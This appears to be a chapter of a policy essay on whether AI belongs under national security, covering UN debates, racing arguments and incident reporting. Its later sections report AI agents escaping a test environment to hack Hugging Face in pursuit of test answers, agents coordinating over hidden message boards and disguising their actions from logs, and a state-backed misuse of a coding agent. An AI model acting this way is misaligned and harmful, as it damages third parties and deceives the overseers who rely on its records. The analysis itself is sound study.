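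McDonald cites research by Jarrod Hayes and Janelle Knox-Hayes that makes the campaign look even harder. They found that security language could persuade some sceptical Americans, but that Europeans responded better to arguments about justice or the economy. The 46 Republicans who voted in 2017 to study American bases fit that finding, but a vote to raise the price of petrol would have been a much harder test.

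## How AI came to be treated as a national security matter, 2023–2026

Britain raised artificial intelligence at the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, sixteen years after it had raised climate change there. Governments already saw AI as a source of power. Vladimir Putin had told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in it would rule the world. A second worry had emerged by May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Since then, the claim that AI endangers everybody has competed with the claim that the danger lies in a rival country getting it first.

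### The first meeting

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that AI threatened peace because people could misuse it and because it was unpredictable. A system that helps people understand biology can also help them build a biological weapon, and the system may behave in ways its makers did not foresee. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* also records Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warning that people had given superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) no practical reason to protect them. Ghana's representative wanted to restrain "individual national ambitions for combative dominance".

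At the UN Security Council's 2023 meeting on AI, Russia's delegate doubted that the subject belonged there. He preferred several years of expert discussion on specialised platforms, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council's AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023), an AI-generated summary. China had said much the same about climate change in 2007, but its speech on AI dealt with ethics, the duties of technology companies and access for developing countries. China's interests may explain the difference, since carbon rules would have burdened China heavily, while most of the leading AI companies in 2023 were American.

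The UN Security Council returned to AI in 2024 and again in September 2025. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members disagreed in the 2025 debate about whether to govern AI centrally or country by country. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, complained that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams" and can't keep up with algorithms. The Council can act quickly, as it did with its 2001 order on terrorist financing, but only when its five permanent members agree, and they have not agreed on AI.

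### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". He thought it plausible that AI systems could do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that superintelligence would follow soon after. He expected the American government to take charge of AI development through what he called "the Project", much as it had built the atomic bomb. He wrote that superintelligence was a matter of national security and that "the United States must win".

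He thought the laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, just when they mattered most. He also argued that the United States could take an extra six months to make superintelligence safe if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by only one or two months. Once an American victory looked certain, in his view, Washington could offer China a deal.

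Aschenbrenner did consider accidents. He thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, quite possibly within months, if no rival was close behind. Anyone who shares that confidence will find much of his plan reasonable. But if the problem takes ten years, a two-year lead helps little, and the race to secure that lead may have used up time that both countries needed.

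The environmental writers Lester Brown and Jessica Tuchman Mathews had used the language of national security to draw attention away from rival states and towards a danger that states shared. Aschenbrenner began with a danger that states might share, but used the same language to draw attention to a rival.

### New names and a new deterrent

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not address free speech. Kyle said its work would not change, and also that the new focus would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against Britain's institutions and way of life.

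Unlike "safety", the word "security" in the institute's new name suggests an attacker. But the institute went on studying whether people could lose control of AI systems, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI do what its developers intend. As with the Pentagon's environmental office in the 1990s, the staff's work is a better guide to the institute than its name. The new name does seem to have made that work easier to defend to the US government, which disliked the word "safety" and renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

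In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expected China to notice it and respond. They argued that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival may use it to dominate everyone else or may lose control of it. Both dangers give the state a motive to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds, starting with spying, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought it could stop any country from racing recklessly to build superintelligence.

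This is a national security argument for restraint, which Daniel Deudney's critics would have welcomed in 1990. It also resembles his own view that nuclear-armed states are safe only if they restrain one another. But he wanted them to do so through arms control, whereas this argument relies on the threat of sabotage. That threat depends on each side knowing what the other is building and where the limit lies. A training run that has become too dangerous is harder to recognise than a missile launch because, from outside, it looks much like the run before it, so a government could attack by mistake or wait too long.

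In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that talk of an arms race has lowered the standards AI must meet before armies and power grids rely on it. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped to found formal risk analysis during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed limiting the risk from a nuclear plant to about 100 deaths a year per million people, and he left the final decision on such limits to society. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now set their own limits and cite competition with China when anyone objects.

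The comparison supports their case less than they suppose. If the Cold War produced strict safety analysis, then rivalry between states doesn't have to weaken standards. Safety depended on who oversaw the work. Civilian reactors had to satisfy regulators, while secret weapons plants contaminated large areas of Washington State and South Carolina. That is a reason to worry about secrecy in particular, as Deudney did.

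### Sears on threats to humanity

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, asked in his 2023 doctoral thesis why great powers so often fail to act against threats to humanity. He drew on the idea of macrosecuritization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to the security of something larger than one state. Sears examined ten attempts to do this on behalf of all humanity, over issues including nuclear and biological weapons, ozone loss, climate change and AI.

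He found that there were usually two competing views, one that humanity was in danger and states had to restrain themselves together, and the other that the nation was in danger and had to stay ahead of its enemies. Where the great powers failed to agree on strong common measures, the national view had prevailed. Atomic energy is the clearest case. In 1946 many scientists and some politicians wanted an international authority to control it, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. The Americans would not give up their bombs until controls were working, and the Soviet government would not admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

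Sears's more successful cases show that the national narrative doesn't always prevail. Comparing these cases with what the leading states had to give up also suggests another explanation.

| Case | Result | What it cost the leading states |
|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | Failed | The Americans' monopoly and the Soviet bomb project |
| Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Largely worked | Little, since five powers kept their bombs |
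| Ban on biological weapons, 1972 | Partly worked | Little for the United States, which had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | Worked | A modest bill, far smaller than the benefit |

States cooperated when they had little to lose. Leaders may have talked about humanity for the same reason, in which case the talk was a result of their interests and not a cause of the agreement. To separate the effect of the talk from that of the interests, a historian would need cases where cooperating required about the same sacrifice and only the way leaders talked differed. Sears's ten cases are too few and too different from each other for that.

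Ozone is also an awkward example because the same treaty can't be very strong evidence for two opposing views. Sears counts it as at least a partial success for the claim that humanity was in danger, while Marc Levy used it to argue that the security label was unnecessary.

### Futerman's attack on Aschenbrenner

Gideon Futerman applied Sears's thesis to "Situational Awareness" within weeks of its publication. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China and only one clearly referred to AI's danger to the human species. Counting words is a crude method, but Aschenbrenner also wrote that the scenario that worried him most was China, or another adversary, stealing the key model.

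Futerman mainly argued that the essay could help bring about the world it described. If officials come to believe that the nation's survival depends on being first, they will race even if nobody is racing against them. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. Futerman therefore doubted that a government would ever use its lead to improve safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped it would. He also expected secrecy to push out cautious scientists, as happened to those who wanted international control after 1945, and to rule out options such as a moratorium or a single international project.

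Much of this repeats Deudney, who also expected the label to direct attention to foreigners and hand the problem to closed institutions that measure success against a rival. One of Futerman's examples supports Deudney's argument better than his own. Futerman wrote that if smoke from a country's power station kills ten people a year across the border, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the station, but if the same country fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launcher becomes conceivable. He took this as proof that people construct what counts as security. Deudney would say that the difference is real, because somebody meant the missile to kill and may fire another.

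Deudney and Futerman disagree about the remedy. Deudney advised environmentalists to avoid security language. Futerman accepts that ordinary politics can achieve a lot, including safety tests, technical standards and better protection of model weights, but he thinks a successful appeal to the survival of humanity would probably be safer in the long run. He is more hopeful about AI than about climate change, because a moratorium would affect far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels and the companies have publicly admitted the danger. Wæver's warning still applies, because an authority able to halt research everywhere in humanity's name would hold an enormous special right, and it is hard to see who could take it away.

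### The replies

Readers who favoured Aschenbrenner's approach objected that AI is too unusual for past cases to be much of a guide. They are partly right. Businesses everywhere want better AI, whereas hydrogen bombs had no commercial market, so a halt would be harder. Experts also still disagree about how dangerous AI will be, while in 1946 almost everyone who knew about the bomb agreed on what it could do. But other differences support Futerman's case. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres, with chips from very few suppliers, and inspectors could find these centres much more easily than a hidden stock of anthrax.

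Another objection is that Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes the failure to reduce the danger, so saying that such failure leaves people in danger is close to circular. Futerman conceded that he had worded this badly and called the definition slippery. The argument needs proof that the national story caused the failure, and the table above gives a reason to doubt that it did.

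The most practical reply was that security officials might be the only people able to act, since a private company can't hold off a determined foreign intelligence service. In the summer of 2024, some readers also expected a Republican government that would treat "AI safety" as a left-wing cause, and thought it might listen to generals and spies but not to academics. Futerman answered that Republicans also care about things other than security, and that a bad approach has the same poor record whether or not a good alternative exists. That is true, but it leaves people who want action soon with very few options.

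### Lock-in and racing

*Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, extends Sears's work with an explanation that relies less on rivalry. When the atomic bomb was new, governments could have restricted it easily but did not agree that it threatened everyone. By the time they broadly agreed, armies, alliances and industries had formed around it. Scholars of technology use the term "Collingridge dilemma" for the problem that control is easiest when people know least about the harm.

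The article's other argument is about rare disasters. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of failure were 1 per cent a year (an invented figure), it would be about 4 per cent over a four-year presidential term and about 63 per cent over a century. Each president can reasonably treat the danger as small and leave it to the next one. Surveys are consistent with this argument, since many Americans and Russians have thought they might well die in a nuclear war without naming it among their country's biggest problems.

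Whether AI belongs under national security depends on what kind of risk it poses. If researchers solve the control problem permanently, the danger passes. Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung have argued that the problem is more like a long struggle with no clear end. In that case, each new model might carry a small risk and a large reward, and a government could be tempted to accept the risk every time. Rivals would make the temptation stronger, but even a country without rivals might give in to it. Discussing AI in security terms at the Security Council wouldn't change that.

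Like Aschenbrenner, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) judged racing by the national interest, but they concluded in *Against Racing to AGI* that it doesn't serve a country's interests. They argued that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves safety researchers too little time. Winning may also bring less than people think, because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. Cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits.

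Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depends heavily on how much a country gains by winning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to a country, losing 20, a safe agreement 70 and a catastrophe nothing. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 68 even if it is perfectly safe (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20), so the agreement is slightly better. If winning is worth 150, a perfectly safe race is worth 98, and the country should prefer the agreement only if the risk of catastrophe from racing is above about 29 per cent. The two sides disagree because they start from different assumptions about these values. Aschenbrenner thinks winning matters more than almost anything else and the risk is manageable, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both. Their case also requires an agreement that each side can trust the other to keep.

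The debate over AI differs from the 1990 debate over the environment. Clean air gave no country a military advantage, so a government had little reason to refuse a clean-up just because its rival would gain as much. AI, however, may give the leading country a real advantage over the others. Some concern with relative gains is therefore rational, and critics of the AI race can't dismiss it as a habit left over from the Cold War.

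### September 2026 at the Council

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. Amodei called the governance of AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today" (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). He wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models and an international system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described a threat that no member could contain alone and that "does not respect the borders we defend". Mathews had made a similar point about ozone and greenhouse gases in 1989.

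Industries rarely bring such warnings about themselves, but there are precedents. The American chemical company DuPont came to support worldwide limits on chlorofluorocarbons in 1986 because it preferred common rules to national ones that would bind it and not its competitors. A cautious AI laboratory has a similar reason to want standards for everyone. Bengio told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, because their own choices had created it. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) offers some evidence for his view, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week after their leaders first called for a slower pace.

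The governments split much as they had over climate, though along different lines. China's ambassador asked for stronger rules and emergency mechanisms that work across borders. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted each government to build its own expertise. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

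### The intelligence chief takes over

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he modelled the group on the Space Force, the military service he created in his first term. The comparison flatters it, because the group is a committee. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

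KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton had called AI a "national security issue" in September and said that no American should consider a pause a good strategy while other countries carried on. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump, meanwhile, described fears about AI as "a hoax", according to The National's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026). An administration can evidently treat AI as a national security matter because it wants to protect the American lead, without accepting that AI itself is dangerous.

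This is close to what Futerman feared, and it counts against the hope that security officials would succeed where safety researchers had failed. But it doesn't prove that the national security label led to the policy. Trump wanted to beat China and avoid new regulation before he appointed Clayton, and he might have chosen the same policy with a commerce secretary in charge. Clayton's report could still recommend precautions.

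### A channel between rivals

The same administration had just agreed to hold regular talks with China on the "risks and benefits" of AI. The White House announced the dialogue on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, along with a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

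Specialists who spoke to VOA described some of what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other side. An obvious example would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents had broken into the American site Hugging Face in July. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks. A government has good reason to report an accident quickly, so that the other doesn't mistake it for an attack, but no such reason to report an attack of its own. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be about as much as relations between the two countries would allow.

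The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pressed for the channel before the summit. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips.

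Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first applying this to "any military decisions" and later only to a "major military operation", which would leave room for a drone that picks its own targets. Even the narrower version would be an advance on the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

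Bessent said in the same interview that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump, back in Washington the next day, was willing to work with China on safeguards but added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Neither man seems to have found this contradictory, and it need not be, since two rivals can compete for the best model while both preferring that no machine starts a war by itself.

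Deudney's favourite precedent, the test ban of 1963, was similar in that it removed a shared danger without ending the arms race. But each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance by their radioactive debris, whereas nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer weighed an AI system's recommendation or acted on it without thinking.

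## Deudney's four differences applied to AI accidents, misuse and rivalry

Whether AI belongs under national security depends partly on which risk a government has in mind. Writers used to sort the risks into two groups. In cases of misuse, somebody uses an AI system to do harm, for example by faking a recording to commit fraud. In accidents, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third group, called structural risks.

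They argued that the first two groups draw attention only to the last step before the harm, and used the outbreak of the First World War as an illustration. On one well-known account, which historians still debate, railway timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways may thus have helped turn a crisis into a war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped one country find another's hidden missile submarines, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if the software never failed.

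Structural risk in this sense also includes monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy. This section covers only rivalry, the part that comes from competition between states or firms. That leaves out much that matters, but it keeps the part most like what defence ministries already deal with.

People also disagree about what "accident" means. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, some contributors wanted a separate category for harm that nobody intended but somebody negligently allowed. Another replied that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX were accidents and that people still blame Boeing. The second usage is more convenient here, so "accident" means harm that no person intended, whether or not someone was at fault.

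### Three cases

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and reduced their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) found no sign of a wider aim and thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, an independent research group that later examined the records, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring system worked. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

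Hugging Face's staff noticed the break-in and stopped it. They called in outside specialists and told the police, but they did not know who was responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI was investigating separately. It learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face when it asked the site to cancel some credentials and heard that the site had already cancelled them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). The White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

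The misuse case began in September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. In November the company reported that a group had used the agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at only a few points in each operation. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the targets and contacted the authorities. The company is the only source for the estimate, and some security researchers complained that its report contained too little technical detail to check.

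US export controls on AI chips are an example of rivalry. In October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. It said that China would use the chips for weapons and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking a few weeks earlier. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

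The department tightened the rules in 2023, after the chip designer Nvidia made slightly slower chips for the Chinese market. President Trump loosened them in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell China a fairly powerful chip if the U.S. government received a quarter of the revenue. China complained to the World Trade Organization, restricted exports of gallium and germanium (two metals used in electronics), and spent heavily on its own chip industry.

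### The four differences

| | Accident: Hugging Face | Misuse: the espionage campaign | Rivalry: chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of threat | A break-in, without violence | Spying, without violence | Fear of a rival's future military strength |
| Scope and source | One American company harmed another | A foreign group used an American product against targets in several countries | Two governments, each of which sees the other as the source |
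| Intention | Nobody meant it, but the agents pursued a goal | Deliberate | Deliberate, though neither side wants the accidents that haste may cause |
| Organisations that dealt with it | The victim, the developer, outside researchers, then regulators and courts | The developer, the targets and the authorities | Trade officials, customs officers and diplomats |
| Nearest comparison | Pollution, with some features of an attack | An attack by a foreign state | An arms race |

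The last row gives the reading that most people would probably reach first. It is a reasonable start, but each part of it needs changing. On this reading, accidents resemble pollution, misuse resembles attack, and security thinking makes rivalry worse. Deudney would therefore leave accidents to civilian regulators and misuse to the security services, and would warn governments against treating the whole subject as a contest.

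Of Deudney's four differences, the kind of threat distinguishes the three cases least. He wanted to reserve "national security" for organised violence, and none of the three is violent. But security agencies have always handled spying, so his narrow definition excludes too much here, as his critics said it did for the environment.

Scope and source are more useful, though the answer changes from one incident to the next. The attack on Hugging Face began and ended in the United States, but a month earlier another OpenAI agent had got into data held by Services Australia, the Australian benefits agency. The espionage campaign came from abroad, as espionage usually does, but it ran through a company in San Francisco that could end it by closing accounts, and few governments have had such a convenient way to stop foreign spies.

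### Why an AI accident is not quite pollution

Deudney thought soldiers could not prevent environmental damage because it comes from nearly everything people do. The worst AI accidents so far, however, have come from a few companies that train the most capable models, and an inspector could visit every leading American AI laboratory in a week. Ozone loss was similar in that governments had only a few chemical manufacturers to deal with.

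Regulators may not be able to deal with only a handful of firms for long. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider another event of June 2026 more worrying than the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models which anyone can download could drive a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. The worm was a demonstration and harmed nobody. But hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents were already in circulation by early 2026, and if downloadable models keep improving, AI accidents will come to look more like soil erosion, with too many sources for anyone to inspect.

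The comparison with pollution is weaker on intention. No person wanted OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but when the test environment kept them from a better score, they found a way round it. In this they acted more like an enemy than a polluter, because pollution does not adapt to get past a barrier.

Deudney's contrast assumed that harm which adapts to a defence has a hostile person behind it, but an AI agent can adapt without one. Engineers at an AI company therefore need to work like people who defend computers against intruders, because they have to expect the agent to find any weakness they leave. Outside the company, most of the tools of national security are of no use. A government can fine the company, but it cannot deter the agent by threatening retaliation or negotiate a truce with it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI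 Risks*, similarly avoids the usual phrase "threat modeling" because it suggests a hostile actor, and some AI risks have none.

American law has the same difficulty. The main federal statute against hacking requires prosecutors to prove that the accused knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit would not bring such a case under the present law (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

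Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could claim it didn't know its agents might do this. After the second or third, he thinks, companies cause any further accidents at least knowingly. As with the makers of chlorofluorocarbons, this knowledge strengthens the case for penalties but doesn't make the company an enemy.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance, a claim that towns and states have traditionally brought over smoke and foul water, and asked the court to make the company abate it. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, after publicly reporting 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control is not necessarily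 a successful attack. But the suit treats the incident much as Deudney would have wished, as harm that a careless business did to its neighbours.

### When an accident looks like an attack

Hugging Face's first statement described an "attacker", an "adversary" and a "campaign". This was a sensible reading of the evidence, because thousands of purposeful actions over a weekend look the same whether or not a person ordered them. OpenAI made a related mistake about its own agents. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the event "primarily as a security issue" and only later saw it as misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their task by means their developers did not want. The security reading led people to ask how the agents got in, and the later reading led them to ask why the agents had tried to get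 in as well.

The confusion did little harm between two American companies that were soon talking to each other, but it would be much more dangerous between the United States and China. In an invented example, a government traces 100 serious break-ins to a rival country, of which 80 are deliberate and 20 are the work of runaway agents. Without further information, the government should put the chance that any one break-in was an accident at 20 per cent. If the rival honestly reported every accident, the government could tell which break-ins were deliberate.

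But a rival would also like its spying to pass for an accident. If it falsely reports 20 of its 80 attacks as accidents, the government receives 40 reports, and only half of them are true. The reports are still useful, because a reported incident has a 50 per cent chance of being an accident, compared with 20 per cent for all incidents. But no cabinet would want to decide about retaliation on those odds. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 would therefore need evidence that the other side can check.

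The agents' own records are the obvious evidence, but they may be unreliable. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, agents had successfully disguised at least some of their actions, for example by making it look as though they had run different commands. METR called this small-scale, but a foreign government with reason to be suspicious might disagree.

Reporting is also slow, because a government can't report an accident that the company responsible hasn't noticed. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the agent entered the Australian systems in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and Australia heard in mid-September. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident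 Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a report delayed by two or three months would come far too late.

### Racing and accidents

The three kinds of risk also affect one another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death a simple accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the woman early enough to brake, so a better vision system would not have helped much. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

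The pressure is harder to relieve between states because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons could fail but thought the United States would build them anyway if its adversaries did and gained from their speed. One careful government or firm may change very little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope explains more than the last skier does.

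The evidence that competition explains the Hugging Face incident is thin. OpenAI acknowledged that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", so the company does trade speed against safety. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that analysts criticised OpenAI for not isolating the test completely. But OpenAI was running the test to learn how dangerous its models were, which a cautious company with no competitors would also want to know. California says that when another agent escaped in September, the training run continued for two hours after OpenAI had detected the problem. Either haste or disorganisation might explain that.

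If racing does cause accidents, the chip controls also affect safety. They may slow a Chinese company that would have been careless, or give American laboratories enough of a lead to be more cautious. They may equally convince Chinese companies that they must cut corners to catch up, and a lead doesn't improve safety if the leader uses it to go faster. Sullivan's aim was the largest possible lead, with no point at which the United States could decide it was far enough ahead to slow down.

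### What to keep secret

Deudney described national security organisations as secretive, and some secrecy is plainly right for AI. Secrecy is justified for model weights because they are easy to copy and impossible to take back. It is also justified for software flaws, but only for a short time. When OpenAI's agents found a flaw in a program, OpenAI told the program's maker so that the maker could repair it before criminals learned of it.

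Incident reports are different, because their value comes from other people reading them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to give independent researchers the complete records. OpenAI instead invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look at one week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts their analysis at 91 pages. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but the researchers' terms did not cover that period. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation, complained that the researchers could not question the internal model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity and that OpenAI had blacked out important details about it.

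This reticence is partly a response to legal risk, and national security is not the main reason for it. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed, and of what the engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another laboratory. A company facing a lawsuit from California therefore has a strong reason to say less. Deudney's worry about secrecy applies here, but some of the secrecy comes from the ordinary legal system he would have preferred to rely on.

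Aviation has dealt with this problem fairly well. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional breaches reported promptly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research institute, recommends trying a similar "safe harbor" for AI companies, along with independent investigations of serious incidents. A security organisation can evidently learn from accidents too, if it keeps finding the cause separate from assigning blame. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds a confidential inquiry to learn the cause and a separate one whose findings the public and the courts can see.

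Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the material looked like hacking. They then used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run. It comes from Zhipu, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had placed on its trade blacklist in January 2025. An American company therefore used an open Chinese model to investigate an American accident while Washington was trying to slow China's progress.

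### Absolute and relative gains

In the earlier example of two neighbouring states, a clean-up treaty worth 2 to each became worthless once each state counted only its lead over the other. States are more likely to count this way for some AI risks than for others, depending largely on where the harm falls.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that state A has found a reliable way to contain runaway agents. If A gives the method to its rival B, the yearly chance of a serious accident in B falls from 10 to 5 per cent. Such an accident does 100 units of damage to B and a fraction *s* of that to A, because some of the harm crosses the border. Sharing the method therefore reduces the expected yearly damage by 5 units for B and 5*s* units for A.

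If A cares only about its own gain, it should share the method if any damage crosses the border. If it cares only about its lead, it should never share the method, because sharing changes that lead by 5*s* − 5, which is at best zero. If it gives the two equal weight, the total is 10*s* − 5, so it should share only if more than half of the damage would spill over. If the method also lets B run bolder experiments, and so strengthens B by 2, the total falls to 10*s* − 7 and the threshold rises to 70 per cent.

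Accidents therefore fall into different categories depending on *s*. If agents from a Chinese laboratory wreck a Chinese company, *s* is close to zero and an American government that thinks like Sullivan has little reason to help. A worm that spreads to every country has a much higher *s*. If people lost control of an AI system far more capable than themselves, *s* would be about 1 and a lead would be worth nothing to anybody. The largest accidents give rivals the strongest reason to count absolute gains, but rivals also disagree most about how likely those accidents are. A president who puts the probability of such an accident near zero will see nothing to gain from sharing.

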